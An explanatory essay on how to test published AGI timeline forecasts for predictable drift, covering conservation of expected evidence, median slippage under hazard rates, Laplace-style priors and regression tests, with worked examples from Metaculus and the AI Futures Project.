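# Testing AGI Timeline Forecasts for Predictable Drift

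## Why a rational forecaster cannot expect to revise in a known direction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or a named milestone near it, will arrive. Forecasters usually summarize it by its median, the date by which they give a 50% chance of arrival. A revision is a change between two successive forecasts of the same event. Since 2020, most revisions have moved toward earlier dates.

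Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' probability forecasts, publishes the best-known series of AGI forecasts. In 2020 its median forecast put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, even though it had moved two years later over the previous twelve months.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, made a similar but shorter run of revisions in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. (An AI counts as an Automated Coder once an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.) In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. In November, Lifland,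 Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a different milestone, an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group had reasons each time, including faster growth in the length of coding tasks that models can finish in April and an outside estimate in November that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

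When forecast dates keep moving earlier, as in these runs, some people complain that the forecasters should have noticed the pattern and moved the whole way at once. Probability theory supports a narrower version of this complaint than most of them have in mind.

### The rule and its proof

Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis H the probability P(H) and is about to learn whether some piece of evidence D turns up. The law of total probability splits P(H) into the cases with and without D, and the definition of conditional probability rewrites each part:

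P(H) = P(H and D) + P(H and not-D)

P(H) = P(H|D) × P(D) + P(H|not-D) × P(not-D)

P(H|D) is the forecaster's belief in H after seeing D, and P(H|not-D) is the belief after failing to see it. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the possible later beliefs, each weighted by its chance of occurring, and it equals today's belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. LessWrong's reference entry of the same name gives its mathematical names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

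Subtracting P(H) from both sides turns it into a statement about revisions:

0 = [P(H|D) − P(H)] × P(D) + [P(H|not-D) − P(H)] × P(not-D)

Unless the evidence is irrelevant, the two brackets have opposite signs, and the less likely revision has to be the larger one.

The rule extends to any number of steps and any variety of evidence. Write p(t) for the probability that a forecaster gives to a fixed event at time t. Then

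p(t) = E[p(t+1) | what is known at t]

where E[ ] stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen next. A series with this property is a martingale: its expected next value, given everything known now, is its present value. Drift is an average revision that departs from this benchmark.

The proof assumes that the forecaster remembers what they have learned, revises by conditional probability, and is asked about the same event both times. People who expect to forget something, or to be persuaded by a bad argument, can foresee a revision but have no reason to make it early.

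### A belief of 0.80

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.80 that an AI system will pass a fixed test by the end of 2030. A new model is about to come out, and it will either keep up with the recent trend or fall short of it. The forecaster thinks the new model has a 95% chance of keeping up if a system will pass the test in time, and a 70% chance if none will.

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 800 end with a pass, and the new model keeps up in 760 of those. It also keeps up in 140 of the 200 futures without a pass. The model therefore keeps up in 900 futures, 760 of which end with a pass, so the belief after good news is 760/900, or 0.844. The model falls short in 100 futures, 40 of which end with a pass, so the belief after bad news is 0.40. The weighted average of the two beliefs is 0.9 × 0.844 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.80.

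A rational forecaster can know that the next revision has a nine in ten chance of being upward, provided that the possible fall is nine times as large as the possible rise. The rise is small because the good news was mostly expected. Someone who bet only on the direction of the revision would usually win, but someone whose winnings and losses were proportional to its size would break even on average.

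Now let four models come out in turn, each with the same chances.

| Models released, all on trend | Belief | Chance of an unbroken run this long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 70% |

In 70% of cases, a forecaster who makes no mistakes will revise upward all four times. In the other 30%, at least one model disappoints and the final belief averages 0.49, which brings the overall average back to 0.80.

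The rule requires the average expected revision to be zero, but one direction can still be more likely than the other, and the path can take many shapes. The forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* and the discussion under it give two contrasting examples, both martingales that start from a 50% belief that AI will cause a catastrophe. In the first, the belief is equally likely to move up or down by one percentage point at each step until it reaches 0 or 100%, which takes 2,500 steps on average. In the second, the catastrophe is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next ten years and cannot happen afterward, so the belief falls by about a tenth of a point each week but jumps to 100% if the catastrophe happens.

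### The dispute of 2022

In March 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that Metaculus users' estimate of the probability that Russian forces would capture Kyiv by April had fallen almost every day. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) showed it dropping from 69% to 14% in two weeks. Alexander reasoned that if a stock fell for twenty days in a row, somebody would bet against the decline around day ten and stop it.

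Alexander first suspected that the slide came from how Metaculus combines forecasts, since old entries can stay in the average and slow its movement. But Polymarket, a betting exchange that should not have this problem, had the same slide. The remaining explanations were that Ukraine had a run of lucky breaks, that evidence for a single underlying fact (Russian weakness) came out gradually, that forecasters updated too little, or that they updated too much because Ukrainian propaganda was so good.

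Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the slide need not involve any error. The probability that an atom of iodine-131 will have decayed by 1 April falls each day the atom survives, and jumps to 100% if it decays. One reader recalled that Mexican pesos had long earned more than dollars, which looked like riskless profit until Mexico devalued the peso.

A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post written in response to Alexander, gave a numerical example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and a forecaster predicts whether a zero will come up. The correct probability starts at 65% and, as long as no zero appears, falls to 61%, 57%, 52% and eventually 0%. Until a zero appears, each roll has a 90% chance of lowering the forecast and a 10% chance of raising it to 100%, so the expected change is exactly zero.

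None of this proves that the Kyiv forecasters did well. One of Alexander's readers thought most of the drop in the odds should have come in the first week, when it became clear that Ukraine's army would fight and that Russia's had severe problems. A Polymarket trader who had helped push down the odds of President Zelenskyy losing office attributed most of that drop to traders realizing how inefficient Russian troop movements had been, and little of it to the passage of time.

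Yudkowsky applied the argument to AGI a month later, in two remarks that the pseudonymous writer Jotto999 quoted and criticized in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). On 18 April, after Metaculus timelines had shortened by about five years, Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability) spends a lifetime watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", while their own beliefs follow "a random epistemic walk". On 12 May, after the forecast had shortened by about another five years, he wrote that people had waited for "an obvious whack on the head that would predictably arrive later".

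Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had published no scored forecasts of his own, so nobody could check whether he had been ahead. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his April remark implied Metaculus would move again within three years, and that it had moved within a month. He counted this as a successful advance prediction.

Another commenter was unimpressed, and gave an 80% chance that the median on Metaculus's general AI question would shorten by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would lengthen by five years. Both happened. The median moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later to March 2038. Someone can easily predict that a volatile forecast will make large moves without knowing which way it will move on average.

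The news may not have been as stale as Yudkowsky thought. A Metaculus forecaster explained in the same thread that the question required a single system that could handle both language and games, and that it had been unclear whether anyone would bother to build one. Then DeepMind released Gato, which did both. Its release gave forecasters new information about what researchers were choosing to work on, which justified at least some revision.

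Gregory Lewis responded to both Alexander and Yudkowsky in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Lewis argued that, as in the worked example, a forecast has to equal the expected value of the later forecast, but one direction of revision can be much more likely than the other if the possible revisions are skewed.

Deadlines produce this kind of skew, as with the die, but Lewis argued that it is far more general. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning re-election as president of France. Anyone who agreed should also have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron more often than not, because news tends to favour the eventual winner. Lewis supposed that good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. The average of the possible revised forecasts is then 60% only if good news is twice as likely as bad. Forecasts of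 quantities and dates are often skewed too, so the benchmark for a median date is a separate problem.

Lewis also explained why being "ahead of the crowd" is poor evidence of skill. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, and nine of them happen. Someone who gave 99% every time would see the crowd move toward them on nine of the ten questions, but would still be the worse forecaster, with a Brier score (a penalty based on squared errors, so lower is better) of 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180. Lewis would rather test calibration directly, by checking whether events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. Forecasters who update too slowly should also look increasingly underconfident the more times they revise their forecast on a question. Both checks need many resolved questions.

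Lewis is right about the mathematics. Yudkowsky's "random walk" fairly describes rational belief only if it means a martingale. It is wrong if it means that upward and downward revisions should be equally likely.

The skew argument helps AGI forecasters less than the Macron example might suggest. Skew normally makes most revisions move towards the outcome the forecaster already thinks likelier. Somebody who in 2020 put the median 50 years away must have given AGI by 2035 a fairly low probability, and by Lewis's reasoning should have expected to lower it most of the time, but that probability rose. The martingale rule also limits how often a long climb can happen. A belief that starts at 0.10 can reach 0.50 at most one time in five, because if it got there more often, the average later belief would exceed 0.10 even if every other path ended at zero. A one-in-five event doesn't show that forecasters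 were irrational. But if they were rational, AGI timelines must have shortened because they saw evidence they had thought unlikely, and ordinary skew does not explain that.

A commenter on Lewis's essay agreed that rational beliefs need only be martingales, but thought that one-directional paths were still some evidence of sluggishness, because sluggish forecasters produce them more often. The commenter guessed a likelihood ratio of 2:1 for Metaculus, and admitted that the number was made up. That ratio would raise the probability of sluggishness from 50% to 67%, or from 20% to 33%.

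The logic is sound, but the ratio depends heavily on the question. In the four-model example, a perfect forecaster produces an unbroken rise 70% of the time. A sluggish one can do so at most 100% of the time, so the direction of the four revisions can favor sluggishness by at most 1/0.70, or about 1.4:1. For a belief that started low and climbed, an unbroken rise is less likely under perfect updating, and the ratio could be much higher.

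### Why log-odds drift

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* compared day-to-day changes on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a reader asked whether the analysis used log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Many forecasters like this scale because they can add up independent pieces of evidence on it. In the worked example, each model that keeps up adds 0.31 to the log-odds, and each disappointment subtracts 1.79.

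In this example, the log-odds drift upward even though the probability has no drift. With a 90% chance of the gain and a 10% chance of the loss, the expected change in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.31 − 0.1 × 1.79, or about +0.10.

The cause is the curvature of the scale. Above 0.5 the log-odds curve bends upward, so the average of the transformed values is higher than the transformed average. Below 0.5 it bends the other way. Another commenter on the same post worked out the general result. For small revisions it comes to

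expected change in log-odds ≈ ½ × [1/(1−p)² − 1/p²] × expected squared change in p

which is positive when p is above 0.5, negative when it is below, and zero at exactly 0.5. A rational forecaster should therefore expect their log-odds to move further toward the side they already favour. Anyone who tests log-odds for zero drift will convict forecasters who have done nothing wrong, so the test should use the probabilities themselves.

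### What a violation would mean

Suppose a test finds drift, so that the expected next forecast, given public information at time t, was p(t) + d. Anyone could have forecast p(t) + d at time t, and if the later forecasts were sound, doing so would have reduced the expected squared error by d². For example, if a forecast of 0.30 was expected to rise to 0.40, forecasting 0.40 from the start would have reduced the expected squared error by 0.01.

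The rule covers only revisions that could be predicted from public information. Somebody with private knowledge or a better argument can often predict which way other people will revise, and this does not make those people irrational given what they knew. If Yudkowsky foresaw the shortening in 2022 for reasons that nobody else had, the Metaculus forecasters did not break this rule, but they probably did if his reasons were public.

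A predictable revision shows a problem with today's forecast only if the later forecast is sound. If enthusiasm is about to make everyone's forecasts worse, the revision is predictable, but today's forecast needs no correction.

A forecast can also be wrong without showing drift. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. But this was a single period in which everyone faced the same surprise, and good forecasters are sometimes surprised. The error would count as drift only if the information available at the start had pointed to the surprise.

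Finding drift in Metaculus's 2020 forecast would not show that 50 years was too long, because nobody can know that until AGI arrives. A forecast that shows no drift can also be inaccurate. Someone who says 10% every year will have an average revision of zero until the question resolves, however wrong the 10% is.

### Three kinds of record

The rule describes one reasoner with a good memory and a fixed question, and real records of AGI forecasts depart from that in different ways. Platforms such as Metaculus publish a community prediction that combines many people's forecasts. It can change because people changed their minds, but also because new people joined or old forecasts lost weight. Its main advantage is that it provides daily values over several years.

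Surveys of AI researchers come years apart. When the organizers draw a fresh sample each time, the data don't show how any individual's forecast changed, and a change in the average answer may reflect a change in who answered.

Individual modelers like Kokotajlo come closest to the reasoner in the proof, since the same person makes each forecast and often explains why it changed. But they publish only a few revisions, and they sometimes switch milestones, as the AI Futures Project did in 2026 when it changed its headline milestone from the Automated Coder to the AI researcher.

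## How a forecast date should move when nothing happens

The rule that revisions should average zero applies to the probability of a fixed event. Most AGI forecasters instead publish a date, usually a median, which should move later even when nothing happens. Each year that passes without AGI rules out some of the earliest dates in the forecast, so the median of the remaining dates is later. A test that uses "no change" as its benchmark will therefore count some correct revisions as errors and miss some forecasters who should have moved their dates but didn't.

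### How fast each number should drift

A forecast distribution gives a probability of AGI by any fixed year, a mean date and a median date. The previous section proved that the fixed-year probability is a martingale. The mean date is also a martingale if it is finite. A forecaster can calculate it by starting with today's date and adding, for each year from now on, the probability that AGI will still not exist when that year begins. Each of these is the probability of a fixed event, so its expected change is zero, and the same is true of their sum. The median is the date when the cumulative probability crosses 50%, and its expected change need not be zero.

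To find how far the median moves in a quiet year, let S(t) be the probability, on the original forecast, that AGI has not arrived by date t. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per year that AGI arrives at t, given that it has not arrived before, so S(t) falls at the rate h(t)S(t). If the present is s and AGI is still missing, the median m is the date by which half of the remaining probability is used up:

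S(m) = ½ × S(s)

Now let s move forward while the forecaster learns nothing except that AGI has not arrived. Differentiating both sides gives

h(m) × S(m) × dm/ds = ½ × h(s) × S(s)

Since ½ × S(s) is the same thing as S(m), the survival terms cancel:

dm/ds = h(s)/h(m)

The median therefore slips later at a rate equal to today's hazard divided by the hazard at the median date.

*On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* (Gupta and Bradley, 2008) gives the standard result from reliability statistics that the expected remaining wait, e(s), changes at the rate h(s)e(s) − 1. The mean date is the present plus this wait, and the present advances by one year per year, so the mean date moves later at the rate h(s)e(s). A similar calculation shows that the probability p of AGI by a fixed year falls at the rate h(s)(1 − p).

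AGI arrives at rate h(s). When it does, p jumps by 1 − p to 1, and the mean date drops by e(s) to the present. On average, these rare jumps exactly cancel the slow drifts in p and the mean date, but they usually don't cancel the drift in the median.

The balance between the slow drift and the jump is of limited use to a tester because AGI has not arrived in any year of the forecast record so far. The record contains only the drift, so the right comparison is with the drift expected when AGI does not arrive.

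### A constant hazard

If the hazard is the same every year and the median is ten years away, the hazard is ln 2 / 10, or 6.9% a year, which gives a 6.7% chance of arrival during the next year. Today's hazard equals the hazard at the median date, so a year without arrival moves the median a full year later, and it is still ten years away. Statisticians call such a distribution memoryless. The usual example is a radioactive atom, whose expected remaining life does not depend on its age.

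The mean wait with this hazard is 1/0.069, or 14.4 years. Counting both dates in years from the start, the forecaster's position after one year looks like this:

| What happens in the first year | Chance | Mean date | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 6.7% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AGI does not arrive | 93.3% | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| Weighted average | | 14.4 | 10.3 |
| Forecast at the start | | 14.4 | 10.0 |

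The mean returns to 14.4, as it should, but the median does not return to 10. A rational forecaster with these beliefs therefore expects their median to move three to four months later over the year, even after allowing for the chance that AGI arrives.

### A rising hazard

Few AGI forecasters believe the hazard is constant. They think AI systems are improving, and that AGI is more likely to arrive in any given year of the 2030s than this year. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year now and 8% a year at the median date. The median is then currently moving later at a rate of one eighth of a year per year, or about six weeks per year. If the hazard rises linearly between those values, the median is 15.4 years away, and a full year without AGI moves it later by about eight weeks, because the hazard rises during that year.

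Forecasters seldom publish hazard rates, but many publish a curve showing how they spread their probability over the years. In terms of this curve, the slip equals half the curve's height today divided by its height at the median date.

*Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 35% chance of arrival during the US presidential term that begins in 2029. His median, 2030, falls in that four-year term, so the probability near the median is roughly 9% a year. Each quiet year therefore moves the median later by half of 10/9 of a year, or a little over six months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that their medians for this milestone had moved about a year and a half earlier in three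 months. The passage of time alone would have moved Kokotajlo's about seven weeks later, so the news moved it earlier by nearly 20 months, not 18.

### The same quiet spell as a falling probability

The ten-sided die from the comments on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* has a constant hazard of 10% per roll. The same beliefs about the die can look very different depending on the units of the forecast. A forecaster can give the chance of a zero within ten days or, if the rolling continues past day ten, the date of the first zero.

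| Rolls so far, all without a zero | Chance of a zero by day 10 | Median date of first zero | Mean date of first zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | day 7 | day 10 |
| 3 | 52% | day 10 | day 13 |
| 6 | 34% | day 13 | day 16 |
| 9 | 10% | day 16 | day 19 |
| 10 | 0% | day 17 | day 20 |

The probability falls faster each day, from four percentage points on the first day to ten on the last. The forecast dates move exactly one day later each day. The forecaster has learned nothing about the die, and the chance of a zero on the next roll stays at 10%.

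The chance that an event happens in the next period can rise even as the chance that it happens by the deadline falls. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine searching a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that a letter is in the desk, and it is equally likely to be in any drawer. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both are 33%. In another of their examples, a geneticist's dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist rightly thought the call was less likely to come at all, but more likely to come in the next few minutes. Similarly, with each year that passes without AGI, a forecaster can become less confident that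 it will arrive by 2040 and still think it more likely to arrive in the coming year than they thought a year earlier.

The desk example also shows what happens to a median when the event may never occur. The median starts at the fifth drawer and moves half a drawer later with each empty drawer. After seven empty drawers, the letter is probably outside the desk, so there is no median.

### Learning from failure

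So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the hazard. Nobody knows the hazard for AGI, and a year without AGI is some evidence that it is lower than people thought, which moves the forecast date even later.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) explains why the estimated hazard should fall when nothing happens, even if the true hazard never changes. A forecaster who doesn't know the true hazard gives some weight to each of many possible constant hazards. High hazards predict early arrival, so each quiet year shifts weight away from them and lowers the average. Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the simplest version, in which an urn holds an unknown fraction of black balls. If every fraction is equally likely beforehand and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2), and the median wait for a black ball is about n more draws. If each draw is a year, the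 median arrival date after n quiet years is about n years away. Each further quiet year therefore moves that date back by two years, one from the passage of time and one from the lower estimated hazard.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson treated each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which most people regard as the start of AI research, as a failed trial. Laplace's own rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implied that researchers in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson replaced it with a formula that lets the user choose a starting point:

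chance of success next year = 1/(N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the probability that the first year succeeds, n is the number of failed years, and v is the number of "virtual successes". The higher v is, the more slowly the estimate falls with each failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates this with a forecaster who begins at 1/100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

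Davidson's central choice for calendar years was N = 300 and v = 1. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. With v = 1, the median comes after 363 more trials, in 2383. When 2021 passed without AGI, the annual chance fell to 1/365, a drop of less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but the median moved back two years to 2385, 364 trials after 2021. The probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2% to 4.0%.

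After many failures, the median date moves later by about 2^(1/v) years with each further year without AGI. The shift is four years if v is 0.5 and about 13 months if v is 10. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1, so on this model a forecaster whose date moves two to four years later every year may be updating correctly.

Ord's mathematics partly answers how much of this applies to a forecaster who follows AI closely. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, but the forecaster has no idea how steeply, the median still moves later by about 1.4 years per quiet year in the long run. If the hazard rises exponentially, the effect fades. Ord compares this with human mortality. Statisticians have watched so many people die that they learn almost nothing new about death rates when one more person survives to 70.

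Davidson acknowledged that his framework leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI and how quickly they are approaching it, which for some people is the most important evidence. Someone who thinks AGI needs at least three more years of progress learns nothing from its absence this year, because they already expected it. The two-year slip is the benchmark for a forecaster who knows only that people have tried and failed, and it would do little to justify a similar slip by anyone who publishes detailed models of AI progress.

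### When expected progress does not appear

"Nothing happened this year" can mean that AGI did not arrive, or that the progress a forecaster expected on the way to AGI did not appear. The formulas above cover only the first meaning, but the second matters much more for most forecasts.

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives a clear example. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 at about 25%, partly because there were decent arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast. The research organization METR measures how long a task AI models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time the task takes a person. This length was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. That was respectable progress, but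 Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was plausible, and it did not happen. Greenblatt lowered the probability for the start of 2029 to about 15% and the probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

The absence of full automation in 2025 explains very little of the drop from 25% to 15%. Even if Greenblatt had thought there was a 2% chance of it within the year, which seems high, the formula h × (1 − p) would take only 1.5 points off the 25%. The rest of the drop came from not seeing faster progress. To be consistent, Greenblatt must also have been prepared to raise the forecast sharply if that progress had appeared. For instance, if very fast progress had a one-in-four chance, seeing it should have raised the forecast for 2029 to 55%, since ¼ × 55% + ¾ × 15% = 25%.

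Greenblatt also thought there was a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure, because another year on or above the trend made it safer to extrapolate. This did not outweigh the disappointment, but steady progress is evidence against a stall as well as against a sudden acceleration. Whether the median moves earlier or later depends on which of the two had more weight in the forecast.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines, partly because new models had continued the fast trend in METR's measurements that began in 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his to 4.5. They had not assumed that the fast trend would last, so each new model that stayed on it made a return to the slower trend seem less likely.

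To tell whether a year was quiet in this second sense, a tester needs to know what the forecaster expected. The AI Futures Project makes this unusually easy because it checks actual events against *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Most forecasters leave no such record, so only they can tell whether a given model release came earlier than they expected.

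Even the first sense can become hard to define. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below but enter without noticing a boundary. He also mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued current systems already count as AGI. Someone who uses that threshold would not count 2026 as a year when nothing happened.

### Why the median usually creeps earlier and occasionally jumps later

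AGI forecasts have long right tails. In Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord described it, the most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own forecast, for AI that transforms the world, had a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. That range starts nine years before the median and ends almost 90 years after it.

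Lewis attributed this kind of skew to hard minimums. AGI can arrive arbitrarily late, but not in the past. Lewis expected most revisions to move a skewed forecast toward its most likely value, and occasional evidence to move it far out along the tail. For example, an investor's estimate of a young start-up's value should usually drift down toward zero and occasionally rise sharply.

Suppose that at the start of 2026, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the current trend in AI will hold and a 40% chance that it will stall. AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2040 if the trend holds, or between 2040 and 2100 if it stalls. If a stall is coming, there is a 25% chance that it will become visible within the next year. The forecaster therefore has a 90% chance of seeing a year of on-trend progress.

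| | Chance | AGI by 2040 | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the start | | 60% | 2038.3 | 2049 |
| On-trend year | 90% | 67% | 2037.5 | 2046.7 |
| Stall appears | 10% | 0% | 2070 | 2070 |
| Average after one year | | 60% | 2040.8 | 2049 |

In this example, AGI cannot arrive before 2030, so the hazard is zero until then and the passage of time alone does not change the forecast. The median still moves in response to news about progress. There is a 90% chance that progress stays on trend and the median moves ten months earlier, and a 10% chance that a stall appears and the median moves more than 30 years later. If a quarter of the remaining hidden stalls become visible each year, there is a 77% chance of three on-trend years in a row, which would move the median from 2038.3 to 2037.5, 2036.9 and then 2036.4. Even a forecaster who makes no mistakes will therefore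 usually make a series of small revisions in the same direction.

Forecasters who add a year or two to allow for unexpected problems should likewise remove a little of that extra time whenever none turn up. In an earlier forecast of a superhuman coder, Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028, and Lifland moved it to 2030 because of "unknown unknowns". Lifland and colleagues were still making such adjustments in August 2026.

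Unsurprising news can move a median only so far. If the forecaster gave the news a probability q, learning it can multiply the probability of any other event by at most 1/q. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the new median date, so before the news that chance must have been at least q/2. On-trend progress in the example had a 90% chance, so the new median could not be earlier than the date by which AGI used to have a 45% chance of arriving, and 2037.5 is exactly that date.

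A tester can work backward from a change in the median by taking the probability that the old forecast gave to AGI by the new median date and doubling it. If the forecaster updated correctly, this is the highest probability they could have given to the news that caused the change. A move to the old 40th percentile could result from ordinary news, but a move to the old 10th percentile requires news that the forecaster thought had at most a 20% chance of arriving.

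### What to test

The best quantity to test is the probability of AGI by a fixed year, because its benchmark holds for a distribution of any shape. If the old forecast gave F(s) to arrival before the new forecast and F(D) to arrival by the deadline, then the expected new probability, given that AGI has not arrived, is

[F(D) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

Someone who gave AGI a 2% chance of arriving before their next forecast and a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 should expect to lower the 2040 figure to 28.6% next time if AGI hasn't arrived by then. This correction is usually tiny for forecasts from around 2020, but it is always downward, so a tester who ignores it will be slightly too lenient toward a forecaster whose probability has been rising. With a 10% chance of arrival before the next forecast and 50% by the deadline, the expected new figure is 44%, and the correction is too large to ignore.

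The tester should choose the year before looking at the revisions, preferably one to which the first forecast gave a middling probability, so that the probability has room to move both ways. A deadline that is too close raises the problem of the die again, and it eventually passes, as the forecast date for Metaculus's question on a weaker form of AGI did. Using two or three years is better than using one, since Greenblatt's reasoning shows that the same news can move the probabilities for 2029 and 2033 in different directions. These are not independent tests, though, because all the probabilities come from one person's view of one event.

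Many records contain only median dates, so comparisons have to use medians. If the first forecast included a full distribution, it can be used to calculate where the median should be now if the only news is that AGI has not arrived. The new median should be the date at the percentile of the old forecast equal to 50 plus half the percentage chance it gave to AGI arriving by now. For example, if the old forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by now, the new median should be the old 55th percentile. The R package *reslife* (2023) does the equivalent calculation for common survival distributions, under the name "median residual lifetime".

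This correction does not deal with skew. The forecaster in the stall example had nothing to correct for, yet their median would move two and a half years later on average, even though nine in ten revisions would move it earlier. A short record will probably miss the rare jump later and make the small moves earlier look like drift. If the new forecast also has a full distribution, the tester can avoid the problem by checking the probability it gives to AGI arriving by the old median date. That probability was 50% in the old forecast by definition, and it obeys the fixed-year rule.

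The mean date is also a martingale, but a bad choice in practice. Moving 1% of the probability from 2100 to 3000 moves the mean by nine years. The mean is infinite under Laplace's rule and undefined for anyone who thinks AGI might never come. Davidson's central estimate gave that possibility an initial weight of 10%.

The tester has to use the same quantity each time, whichever one they choose. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and other newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with a newer median. The median of a right-skewed forecast is later than its most likely year, so this comparison makes the timeline appear to lengthen even if the forecast hasn't changed. For the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord described, the apparent lengthening would be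 two years.

Answers given as "years from now" need to be converted to dates before they are tested. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines* had expected in 2015 that AGI was about ten years away, or around 2025, and later had a median of around 2030. The forecast date had moved about five years later, even though the predicted wait had become shorter.

A forecaster who said "20 years" in 2020 and again in 2026 has moved the date from 2040 to 2046. That shift is right if the forecaster believes the hazard is known and constant. But if the forecaster expected in 2020 that the hazard would rise linearly to eight times its starting level by 2040, six years without AGI justify a delay of only about a year and a half, and the other four and a half years must be explained by bad news.

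## The statistical tests and what each one detects

Given a record of probabilities for one fixed event, a tester can check whether anything known at the time of each forecast would have predicted the next revision. Write p(t) for a forecast and Δ(t+1) for the revision that follows it, p(t+1) − p(t). For a rational forecaster,

E[f(t) × Δ(t+1)] = 0

for every quantity f(t) that somebody could have calculated at time t. The expected revision is zero whatever has happened so far, so multiplying it by a number that is already known leaves it at zero. Four of the main tests differ only in their choice of f(t):

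| Test | f(t) | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revision | 1 | Probability drifts up | Probability drifts down |
| Regression on the last revision | The last revision | Momentum: moves tend to continue | Mean reversion: moves tend to reverse |
| Regression on the current belief | The current belief, minus its average | High beliefs rise relative to low ones | High beliefs fall relative to low ones |
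| Excess movement | 1 − 2p(t) | Beliefs drift toward 0.5 | Beliefs drift away from 0.5 |

The tester should choose the quantities in advance, because anyone who tries enough of them will find one that fits the past by luck. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) introduced the last test in the table. They also simulated biased and unbiased forecasters to see which tests catch which errors.

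As a running example, suppose that every six months a forecaster estimates the probability of AGI by the end of 2035, and the estimates are 0.20, 0.27, 0.34, 0.41 and 0.48.

### The average revision

Most complaints about AGI timelines concern their average direction, so this test comes first. The tester takes each revision, subtracts the revision B that the forecaster should have made on learning only that AGI had not arrived, and averages the results:

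D = (1/n) × Σ [Δ(t+1) − B(t+1)]

The null hypothesis, the claim the test can reject, is that D is zero on average. A positive D means the probability rose more than the forecaster's earlier beliefs implied, and a negative D means it rose less or fell more than they implied.

In the example, all four revisions are 0.07. If the forecaster gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each half-year, the four values of B are −0.008, −0.007, −0.007 and −0.006, which average −0.007. D is therefore 0.07 + 0.007, or about 0.077.

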